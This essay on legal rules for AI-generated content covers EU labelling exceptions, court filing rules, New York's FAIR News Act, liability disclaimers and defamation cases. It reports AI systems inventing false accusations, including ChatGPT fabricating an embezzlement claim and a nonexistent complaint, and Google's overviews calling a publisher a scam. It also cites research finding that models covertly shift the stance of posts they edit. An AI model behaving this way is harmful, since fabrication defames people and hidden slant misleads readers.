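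The term "editorial responsibility" comes from the European Media Freedom Act of 2024, where it means control over what a media service publishes. The Commission wants regulators to read the AI Act's term in line with media law but treats the two terms as distinct, so a listed company or a public agency can also hold editorial responsibility for what it publishes.

The two definitions don't match perfectly, because a person can have editorial responsibility under media law without being liable to anybody, whereas the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act refer to legal responsibility. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. For now it is safest to assume that the exception creates no new right to damages. If an official approves an AI-written storm warning that turns out to be badly wrong, the civil protection agency can meet both conditions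 even if national law protects it from claims. The builder's chances likewise depend on his country's defamation law. To leave out the label, a publisher must have the text checked and name someone responsible for it, but the exception doesn't determine whether that person can be made to pay.

### Deepfakes and chatbots

The AI Act does not accept accountability in place of a label for deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Suppose the news site illustrates its corrected story with a realistic AI-generated video of the builder entering the courthouse. The text needs no label, but the site must label the video even if the editor-in-chief has approved it and the publisher accepts full responsibility. Like the cloned recording of the politician's voice, the video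 is still fabricated after an editor has checked it, however carefully.

The Act has only two concessions for deepfakes. It exempts uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime, and it lets evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil them, for instance in the opening credits. A label doesn't make a harmful deepfake lawful, so the builder could still object to the video under laws that protect people's images.

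The text rule doesn't cover a chatbot's unpublished answers. Companies also have a separate duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and promising to review the answers doesn't remove it. In practice, no editor could read every answer before users do.

The exception for reviewed text also does not change the provider's duties. The company that makes the language model must put a machine-readable mark on its output, whether or not an editor later checks it. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the mark survives editing, software may therefore be able to identify a reviewed article as machine-written even though readers see no label.

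### What the Code of Practice asks

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June, explains how deployers can show that they qualify for the exception. Signing it is voluntary. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. Everyone else must have a policy for review or editorial control before publication, suited to their size and resources. The policy must name the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures that ensure review takes place. Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible.

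Deployers do not have to record the review of each text. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code would have required them to keep logs identifying the reviewer and the date of approval. Dropping the logs saves small publishers a lot of paperwork. But if the builder complained to a regulator, the site could produce a sound policy and a list of editors and still have no evidence that any of them had read the story about him.

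The Code also loosely describes the text that needs a label as text that has had neither kind of check and for which "no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility". Read literally, this would exempt an unchecked article as long as somebody took responsibility for it. The AI Act requires both the check and the responsible person, as does the Code's own commitment on review, so a publisher would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

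The European Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, did so on 9 July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). The Code had about 190 signatories by the end of July, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page. Companies that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while others must show it another way and may face more requests for information. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, cautions that signing does not guarantee compliance, because national authorities still decide whether a company has met the Act's requirements.

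### Lawyers' arguments and witnesses' memories

Lawyers who file documents in court are already accountable in ways that most publishers are not. If an English lawyer relies on a court case that an AI system invented, judges can criticise the lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay the other side's costs or refer the matter to the profession's regulator. In serious cases they can start proceedings for contempt of court. The lawyer's opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

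In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which keeps the civil courts of England and Wales under review, proposed relying on this accountability for most documents. Lawyers would not have to declare the use of AI in a document that sets out a party's claim or defence, or outlines its legal arguments, as long as it names the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. The council's working group, led by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, expected that it would soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used AI, and feared that declarations would lead to more questions for judges and more delay. One English law firm, Garfield Law, already uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents. Its regulator required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for the firm's compliance with professional standards.

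For trial witness statements, however, the working group proposed requiring the lawyer to declare that AI had not generated the content, including by rephrasing, strengthening or diluting the witness's evidence. Lawyers could still use AI to transcribe what the witness said. This is closer to a ban than to a label, because a lawyer who had used AI to write the statement could not honestly sign the declaration.

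The line exists because English courts want a witness's evidence in the witness's own words. Suppose the builder sues the news site in England, and his solicitor asks a former customer why she cancelled her contract. She says she had read something about fraud and had also been unsure about the price. If the solicitor asks a model to tidy this up, it may write that she cancelled because of the article, and that difference could affect the amount of the builder's damages. The solicitor can check a legal citation, but he has no independent way to check what was in the customer's mind, and she may not notice that the smoother version has changed her meaning. The working group added that statements prepared with AI could mislead the court unless lawyers had to keep a record of the original interview.

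The group proposed disclosure for expert witnesses, who could use AI but would have to explain how and name the tools, unless the use was merely administrative. The paper cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts, 20% of whom had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. The proposals did not cover people who represent themselves, who have no professional regulator. The group suggested that a declaration from them might at least alert the judge to possible errors. On this approach, a named person can replace a declaration only if that person is competent to check the text and has something to lose by not checking it.

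### What the profession replied

The Bar Council agreed that lawyers' own documents need no declaration. It supported the declaration for trial witness statements and wanted it for statements at earlier stages, where AI could just as easily attribute to witnesses things they did not say. It was more doubtful about requiring one from experts, because an opponent might attack an expert for failing to mention that she had used AI as a thesaurus, and trial time would then go to that instead of her opinion.

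The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) took the opposite view on both points in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). It preferred guidance to a formal declaration for witness statements, partly because witnesses may rely on documents without knowing that AI helped write them. But it wanted experts to disclose their use of AI, since a lawyer can look up a doubtful court case but usually can't tell whether a medical report is right. It opposed declarations for documents that name a responsible lawyer because it thought they would produce side disputes about who had used AI and how.

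The Law Society, which represents solicitors, was less willing to rely on existing duties. Carey reports in *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents* that it asked for simple obligations, in prescribed circumstances, to disclose AI use or declare that there had been none. It favoured introducing them gradually, after guidance and training.

According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026), the working group reported broad agreement after the consultation that lawyers' professional duties are sufficient for their own documents, but different views on witness statements. The group noted that some of the worries about AI in witness statements were older problems that courts already deal with through cross-examination and signed statements of truth. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights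 concerns over use of AI* adds that the group was still considering whether any form of disclosure for these statements would help the courts or only complicate their work. The group planned a final report for later in 2026, but in mid-November the project's official page, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

Legal Futures also describes a criminal case that supports disclosure for testimony. A judge had stopped a rape trial because the complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination and had a list of likely questions and suggested answers on their phone. The Court of Appeal ordered the trial to go ahead. The complainant had recorded their main account long before using AI, and the jury could see the AI material and consider it when judging the answers. The appeal judges still thought witnesses should be firmly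 discouraged from preparing this way.

### The Fifth Circuit's rejected certificate

In late 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) reproduces the proposed wording.

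More than a dozen lawyers objected to the Fifth Circuit's proposed AI rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). Some called it unnecessary or ambiguous, and some worried that it would discourage useful AI. Others wanted a stricter rule, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. In June 2024 the judges decided not to adopt the proposed rule. The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds filers that they must already check their documents for truthfulness and accuracy, and warns that "I used AI" will not excuse misconduct. Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown had argued in 2023 that existing rules were enough to hold people accountable for their filings, according to eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024).

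The decision is weaker evidence against disclosure than it appears. A lawyer could have signed the proposed certificate without revealing whether she had used AI, since it covered both possibilities. The judges rejected a second promise to check documents that lawyers already had to check. They also went further than the Civil Justice Council by applying their reminder equally to people without a lawyer, who may be unable to tell a real case from an invented one.

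Some other courts require disclosure. The Civil Justice Council cites a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania who requires filers to identify the AI tool and the passages it generated, and to certify that they have verified every citation. In New South Wales, affidavits must state that AI did not generate their content, but for written submissions the author need only vouch for the citations. Singapore's courts don't ask for a declaration in advance, but may require one later. The Northern District of Texas is a trial court whose appeals go to the Fifth Circuit. Its local rules, dated less than three months after the appeal judges' decision, require lawyers who have used generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose it on the first page.

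## The case for disclosure whoever is accountable

A Texas lawyer who must disclose on the first page of a brief that she used AI is already responsible for every citation in it, but the judge couldn't learn from her signature alone that she had used AI. Many people think readers and customers have a right to the same information, even when a publisher checks its text carefully and is easy to sue. Some object to the deception itself, whether or not it does any damage. Others worry about damage that no court would compensate.

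### Being misled about who is there

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass as human with counterfeit money. A shopkeeper who unknowingly takes a forged banknote and then spends it loses nothing, but forgery is still a crime because money is useful only while people can accept it from strangers without inspecting every note. Dennett feared that AI would destroy the same kind of trust between people, and wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit people and for passing them on.

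Law professors had made similar proposals before him. Tim Wu's 2017 New York Times article *Please Prove You're Not a Robot* proposed making it illegal to deploy a program that hides its identity to pose as a human. Frank Pasquale's 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics* proposes that AI should not counterfeit humanity and should always indicate who created, controls and owns it. The second rule serves accountability, since victims can't sue a company they can't identify. So Pasquale, like Dennett, treats disclosure and accountability as complementary.

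Suppose the regional news site answers complaints through a chatbot called Anna, with a photograph of a friendly woman. The builder writes to her about the false fraud story. Everything she tells him is correct, and the site accepts full responsibility for her answers. He thinks she is a sympathetic person, so he tells her which customers he fears losing and how badly he has been sleeping, which he would not have told a machine. No court would find a false statement in Anna's replies, but the builder has lost the chance to decide what to reveal and to whom, and the site's liability for her answers doesn't restore it.

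This argument is weaker for the site's court reports. A reader wants to know who is on trial and when, and she can get that from a checked report whoever drafted it. The author matters much more to her in a first-person column about a bereavement, because she assumes somebody lived through it, and an editor can't make that true by checking the text. Similar reasoning explains why the AI Act requires a label on deepfakes even when an editor has approved them, and why the Civil Justice Council wanted a declaration for witness statements but not for legal arguments.

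Supporters of labels for all news might answer that most readers still assume a human wrote the court report too, so omitting the label misleads them. That may be true now, but the assumption will probably fade as machine-written news becomes ordinary, and so will this reason for a label. Dennett would have counted the loss of that assumption as part of the damage. This argument for labels doesn't depend on whether they change what readers believe, which is what experiments measure, but it also isn't evidence that labels reduce the number of false stories.

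### Harms that nobody can sue over

The builder can sue over the fraud story because it makes a false statement of fact about him. If somebody instead ran fifty AI-written accounts in the site's comment section, all posing as neighbours who wouldn't hire him, the comments would be opinions, which courts rarely treat as defamatory. The accounts would mislead readers about how many neighbours hold that opinion. But those readers, like the readers of the seven journalists whom the Iranian operators invented, would have no loss to put before a judge.

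This kind of harm can also be unintentional. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve human-written social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. They used classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after editing. Models from several families shifted the posts in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts on feminism more favourable and posts on atheism less so. The scores are only as good as the classifiers, but the researchers got similar results on a second set of texts.

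They then modelled what such edits could do to a whole network. Each person repeatedly mixes her starting opinion with the opinions she sees around her, which the AI has edited. In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion part of the way towards its own position. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI's position is 1, and each edit covers a tenth of the distance, so a single edit takes a post from 0.5 to 0.55. If people give 20% of the weight to their starting opinion and the rest to what they see, the network settles at about 0.64, which is almost three times the shift from a single edit. If they give their starting opinion 80% of the weight, it settles at about 0.51. The effect therefore depends heavily on how easily people influence one another. But nobody in either case publishes a false statement of fact or acquires a claim for damages.

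A label reading "edited with AI" would not have told readers which side the edits favoured. Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature on X in which Grok, X's AI, explains users' posts. Grok's explanations matched the post's stance more often when the post opposed abortion than when it supported abortion rights. The researchers could trace this to one of X's instructions to the model because X had published how the feature works. This supports a right to information, but the useful information was X's instructions, which labelling rules don't require companies to publish.

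The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover these harms, although it is broad in other ways. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link where the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

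The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used it only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim used the data for professional purposes at all. Only individuals can claim. Financial loss on its own, such as the builder's cancelled contracts, doesn't count, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy, though other laws may cover them.

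The Directive also excludes information as such, which fits an earlier ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper, Krone, had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, and in 2021 the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software, and courts have not settled whether a wrong answer makes it defective.

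| Harm | Claim under the Product Liability Directive | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong medical advice injures a user | Possible, if the answer makes the software defective | Negligence or breach of contract |
| A false article costs the builder two contracts | None | Defamation |
| A cloned voice of a politician misleads voters | None | The politician may have one, the voters almost certainly don't |
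| Fifty invented neighbours make an opinion look popular | None | Probably none |
| AI edits tilt many people's posts in one direction | None | Probably none |

The gaps in the table show that damages aren't enough, but not that a label is the remedy, because regulators can act without a victim. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the European Commission can fine them if they don't. It is very hard to prove that a flood of accurate posts has damaged public debate, whereas a regulator can easily see whether a label is there, but the Iranian operators would not have used one.

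### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature passed the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, in June 2026. The Senate voted 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The bill has advanced further than any other state's attempt to regulate AI in news, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and no decision was public by early December.

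The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI to carry a conspicuous notice at the top of the page, image or video, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. It would cover any such content accessible in New York, and its definition of news media includes sport, weather and entertainment. The attorney general could ask a court to stop violations without proving that anyone had been harmed. Fines would be $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If a court treated 200 unlabelled court reports as 200 offences, the regional news site could owe $996,000.

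The NY FAIR News Act's sponsors originally wanted accountability as well. The version they announced in February, described in the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026), would have required a human employee with editorial control to review all AI-made news before publication. Memos collected in the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) show that it contained much else, including a ban on using AI to replace news workers. Legislators removed all of this before the final vote but kept the label. The EU, by contrast, lets publishers leave out the label on text that has been reviewed.

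The bill's main supporters are unions, including the state AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several unions of journalists and writers. The Writers Guild of America East argued in *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) that the public must know whether a human or a computer produced its news. The NewsGuild of New York (2026), a journalists' union, said labels would help people identify human-produced reporting they can trust. Jon Schleuss, who leads its national parent union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them.

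Their evidence that the public wants labels is thin. Senator Patricia Fahy, the bill's sponsor, cited a survey in which 76% of people worried about AI, but according to City & State (2026), they were worried about it stealing and reproducing reporters' work. The unions also have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, and the bill declares a state interest in preserving "human news work". These interests make the bill harder to defend in court as a simple consumer notice, though they don't make the right-to-know argument wrong.

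### Who wrote it, and who checked it

The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, notes that American copyright law doesn't protect works generated entirely by AI, but a human author who uses AI as an assistant keeps the protection. So the bill's exemption depends on how much a person wrote, whereas the EU's depends on whether a person checked the text and somebody took responsibility for it.

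If the editor spends an hour checking an AI-written report of the builder's trial against the court file and finds nothing to change, the AI Act doesn't require a label. New York's bill probably does, since checking facts isn't authorship. If she instead rewrites half the report in livelier prose without checking any facts, the AI Act requires a label and the bill probably doesn't. The New York approach suits the view that readers should know who wrote a text. The European approach is better for a reader who mainly wants to know whether the accusation is true.

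Labels could also let researchers and the public see how much news AI writes. Russell and colleagues needed a detector to measure this, but with reliable labels they could have counted the articles. But suppose New York newsrooms publish 1,000 articles that AI mostly drafted, and reporters rework 900 of them enough to earn copyright, which exempts them from labeling. A researcher who counts labels will then find only 100 and miss nine-tenths of the AI-drafted articles.

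Some newsrooms may also label too much. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) predicts that editors who can't tell whether an article qualifies for copyright will label everything defensively or give up AI altogether. The institute, which favours free markets, offers no evidence for this, but editors do have that incentive. Researchers counting labels would then group a newsroom that labelled an article because software transcribed the interviews with one that published a model's unedited draft. Machine-readable marks from the AI provider would suit researchers better because they don't depend on an editor's judgement about copyright, though they often get lost.

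### The objections from newsrooms

Broadcasters helped form a coalition against the bill. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* objects that stations would be liable because of the tools they used, even if a story was accurate. That is a fair description of the bill, but the same objection applies to any rule about how something was made. Food companies must list their ingredients even when the food is safe. Anyone who thinks readers have a right to know where a text came from will want disclosure even when the text is accurate.

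The broadcasters' point about news from elsewhere is more serious. A local station might broadcast a story from a national service without knowing that AI wrote it, and the bill doesn't require the attorney general to prove that the station knew. Like the booksellers Justice Brennan worried about in Smith v. California, a small station might stop carrying outside stories whose origin it can't establish. The broadcasters also think the practical effect may be minimal, because nearly everything they broadcast is eligible for copyright.

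Publishers and broadcasters fear that the attorney general could investigate how reporters produce their stories, and the bill does give that office the power to issue subpoenas. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that nobody knows how much AI use counts as "substantial", and doubted that a regulator could decide this for individual articles. A newsroom can safely settle the question only by keeping records of how it made each story, and the attorney general could then demand to see those records.

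Calvert also doubts that labels would restore trust in journalism. He cites a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans expressed low confidence in journalists to act in the public's interest, with Democrats more than twice as likely as Republicans to trust them. Much of that distrust is older than generative AI, so labels probably won't cure it. This is an argument against one of the sponsors' reasons, but it doesn't affect the right to know.

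### Why false stories are easier to punish than unlabelled ones

On 25 June 1974, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about the press that explain most of the bill's legal difficulty. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature wanted the newspaper to print his replies to its criticism, as state law required. The Court unanimously struck down the law because editors who had to give up space for replies might avoid controversy, and because even a law that cost the paper nothing would interfere with its choice of what to print. Gertz v. Robert Welch let private people keep suing publishers for defamation if they could prove fault, and it is the source of the rule that the builder must prove fault.

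In a defamation case, a court judges a statement that the publisher chose to make, and an accurate report should be safe. A labelling law applies to accurate reports too, before anybody is hurt, and makes editors print something they would have left out. Calvert therefore expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to labelling laws for news. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

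Justice Brennan, concurring in Tornillo, wrote that the ruling did not settle whether a state could make a newspaper print a retraction after a plaintiff had proved defamation. Such an order would also compel speech, but only after a court had found a particular story false.

New York could reply that state law already requires retailers to disclose when an algorithm sets their prices using customers' personal data. In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the retailers' challenge to that law because he considered the notice factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to consumer transparency, according to the law firm Benesch. He applied a more lenient test from Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The retailers appealed, arguing that the notice expresses a controversial opinion. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, says their argument reverses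 the purpose of the First Amendment.

The lenient test would probably help a state defend a law requiring a shop's sales chatbot to identify itself. It is much less likely to help defend a required label on news articles, which aren't advertisements even though newspapers sell them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill would force newsrooms to take a position in a public controversy, because it singles out one technology. He also fears that an injunction could halt publication, but the bill directs the injunction at the violation, which a publisher could presumably end by adding the label.

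Newspaper labels have an older precedent in a 1912 federal law that required papers using a cheap postal rate to mark paid articles as advertisements. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next year, partly because the label was a condition of the cheap rate, but New York offers newsrooms nothing in return. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Court struck down a fine for an anonymous campaign leaflet, treating the author's name as content she could leave out. If a court treated the fact that an author was a machine the same way, the bill would fail.

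### The vetoed accuracy warning

In November 2026, Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have required an accuracy warning on generative AI systems. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The owner, licensee or operator of a system would have had to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate". According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), the fine would have been $1,000 for every user who didn't get the notice, so an operator that failed to notify 2,000 users could have been fined $2 million.

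Hochul called the bill "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might face "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". She objected that it covered artistic and expressive output that nobody expects to be factual. A notice that the facts may be wrong makes little sense on a tool for writing poems, and would have been hard to defend there.

Technology companies had lobbied for the veto. The trade association CCIA (2026) argued that people stop noticing warnings they see constantly, and that voice assistants might have to repeat the warning before every answer. The second objection relied on wording about "consistently" informing users, which legislators had already removed. Some systems, including ChatGPT, show such a warning anyway, while Grok's is in its terms of service.

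The bill wouldn't have given the lawmakers a claim against Meta. Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, hopes to agree on a new version with the governor next year. A bill limited to systems that answer factual questions would meet the governor's main objection. The FAIR News Act is already narrower because it covers only news media. But its definition of news media includes entertainment, and it would regulate newspapers, whose choice of words the Supreme Court protected in Tornillo.

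## The case for letting a warning limit liability

ChatGPT already shows an accuracy warning like the one Governor Hochul refused to require in New York, and its maker, OpenAI, has relied on that warning to win a defamation case. Some lawyers and legislators argue that a company that is open about its system's weaknesses should owe less, or nothing, when the system gets something wrong.

### Who can check most easily

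Suppose the company that sells the regional news site its language model warns customers that the model may misstate facts and that they must check its output. When the model wrongly describes the builder as a defendant instead of a witness, nobody at the company has read the press release, but the site's editor has it in her inbox and could find the mistake in a minute. If the warning protects the company, the builder can still sue the site, so the editor, who could most easily have prevented the error, still has a reason to check.

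The American think tank AEI, in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), defends this division of responsibility. If a newspaper repeats a false claim that a chatbot made up about someone, that person would have little chance of winning a suit against the chatbot's maker but a better chance against the newspaper. AEI expects this to lead AI companies to warn users often and reduce errors, and journalists to confirm facts elsewhere.

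If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and each takes five minutes to check, a company that vetted them all would need more than 10,000 full-time checkers, and users would have to wait for their answers. A local newspaper prints few enough articles for its editors to read them all, so publisher liability suits it better than it suits a chatbot company.

Full publisher liability could also make chatbots less useful. If one in every 100,000 answers about named people contained a false accusation that cost the company $20,000 in damages and legal fees, the average cost would be 20 cents an answer, which may be more than the company earns from it. The cheapest solution would be to refuse all questions about named people. A homeowner who asked whether a builder had ever been convicted of fraud would then get no answer, even when the correct answer would have helped them both. The German law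 firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), similarly expects that treating every generated response as the company's own statement would encourage overly restrictive moderation. Like Justice Brennan's prediction about booksellers, this is an argument from incentives, and Grünecker offers no data.

The weakest part of the case is that the warning may not reach the person harmed. The homeowner sees it, but the builder loses the contract if she believes a false answer about him. He never agreed to the chatbot's terms of use, and he can't check an answer he doesn't know about. She has little reason to check it, since she can hire somebody else. A warning is fairer when the person who reads it is the one who would be hurt, or when the output reaches the public only through a publisher who is accountable for it.

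A general warning also costs almost nothing to add. If it defeated every claim, a company that displayed it would have no legal reason to make its system more accurate. AEI's prediction that companies will work to reduce errors depends on courts also asking whether the company took reasonable care.

### Immunity in return for technical disclosure

The US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would require more than a general warning. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025 to give certain AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* explains that the immunity would cover errors an AI system makes when licensed professionals use it to serve their clients. In return, the developer would have to publish and maintain a model card, which summarises what a model can do and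 how it performed in tests, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants it to behave. The developer would also have to tell professionals clearly about the system's limitations and the ways it tends to fail. It could withhold some trade secrets if it justified doing so.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the legislation would not grant blanket immunity, because doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers would still have to verify an AI system's output and stand behind their advice.

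Suppose a doctor asks an AI system for a child's dose of a medicine. The developer has documented that the system often gets children's doses wrong, but the doctor doesn't look the dose up, and the child falls ill. Under the bill, the parents could sue the doctor but not the developer. That seems reasonable, since the developer had warned her about this kind of error and she could easily have checked the dose. The rule is harder to defend if the system reports a pattern in a scan that no doctor can see. She would then be liable for an error she couldn't detect, while the developer, who might have been able to correct it, would have no legal reason to try.

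The bill would probably not protect the company that sells the news site its model, because the site's journalists are not licensed professionals. In June 2026, PolicySoup still listed the bill as before the Senate Commerce Committee.

Utah has enacted a much narrower trade. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires some businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI. A 2025 amendment protects a business from penalties under those disclosure rules if its AI clearly identifies itself at the start of the conversation and throughout. The protection doesn't cover what the AI tells the customer, and a business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming the AI for an unlawful statement. A shop whose chatbot introduced itself as AI and then misled a customer about refunds would still be responsible. The Act would have expired in 2025,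 but legislators extended it to July 2027.

### The reader who didn't believe it

Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT linked to embezzlement, lost his case against OpenAI in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, had pasted parts of a real legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the full document. ChatGPT responded that it could not access the internet, but after two more attempts it produced a summary that accused Walters of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, ChatGPT also supplied the complete text of a complaint that did not exist.

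Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact, so Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken ChatGPT's accusation. *Defamation in the AI Era*, an alert from the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists what she relied on. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output, and ChatGPT had indicated that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended before the real lawsuit began. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT invent things before. He had the real complaint to compare, and worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

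Only one of these facts is a general accuracy warning. The message about the link was much more useful, because it gave Riehl a reason to distrust that particular answer. If the homeowner asked about the builder and got a fluent false answer without such a message, she would have only the general warning, and probably no court document to compare the answer with. Quinn Emanuel notes that the ruling leaves open what happens when users don't know a statement is invented.

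Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part, according to extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent facts. She replied that this would amount to strict liability, because even a careful developer would be liable for every mistake its large language model made. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to prevent and warn of such errors "industry-leading", and Walters presented no expert of his own.

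Walters had a good reply to the warnings, comparing ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". A newspaper can't safely print a rumour about the builder just by adding that it may be false, and it is hard to see why a chatbot should be able to. Walters also argued that OpenAI's many warnings proved it knew it was circulating falsehoods. That argument is less convincing because Walters, as a public figure, had to show that somebody at OpenAI knew or suspected that this particular statement was false, and Cason found no evidence that anybody there could have known.

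The case would have failed even without the warnings, because Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much. He notes that if general disclaimers were enough, bringing such cases would be pointless, and that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. Cason's ruling comes from a trial court, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

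### Why Munich treated the overviews as Google's own words

The Munich judges who issued the injunction against Google in May 2026 considered a similar argument that users should know better. The law they applied was more favourable to the victims, because a German court can forbid somebody to repeat an unlawful statement without finding them at fault. Google therefore could not have won by showing that it had taken care.

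The false overviews appeared when somebody typed the publisher's name and accepted Google's autocomplete suggestion, "Betrugsmasche" (scam). One began with "Ja" (yes), described the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. LG München I treated this as Google's own statement because the text answered the question in its own words, with a structure and claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, which didn't mention the publishers. The judges attributed the result to Google because it had introduced the AI and was the only party able to influence its algorithms.

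This also explains why Google's usual protections failed. It could not claim the EU's protection for hosts because it had done more than host other people's material. Germany's highest civil court had also ruled in 2018 that search engines don't have to check pages before listing them and need to act only when a complaint draws their attention to an obvious violation. The court reasoned that search engines have no contact with the pages' authors, and that people couldn't find their way around the internet if search engines had to check everything. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to the overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone, and people can still use the ordinary links without one. Google told the judges that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence.

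The judges also considered a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, under which Google becomes responsible for a suggested search term once it learns of a possible violation. They thought an overview goes considerably further because it gives users an answer, not just a question to ask.

They also worried about the victims of invented claims, who can sue only Google. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the builder would often have no remedy, because a false claim about a business is rarely obvious to an outsider.

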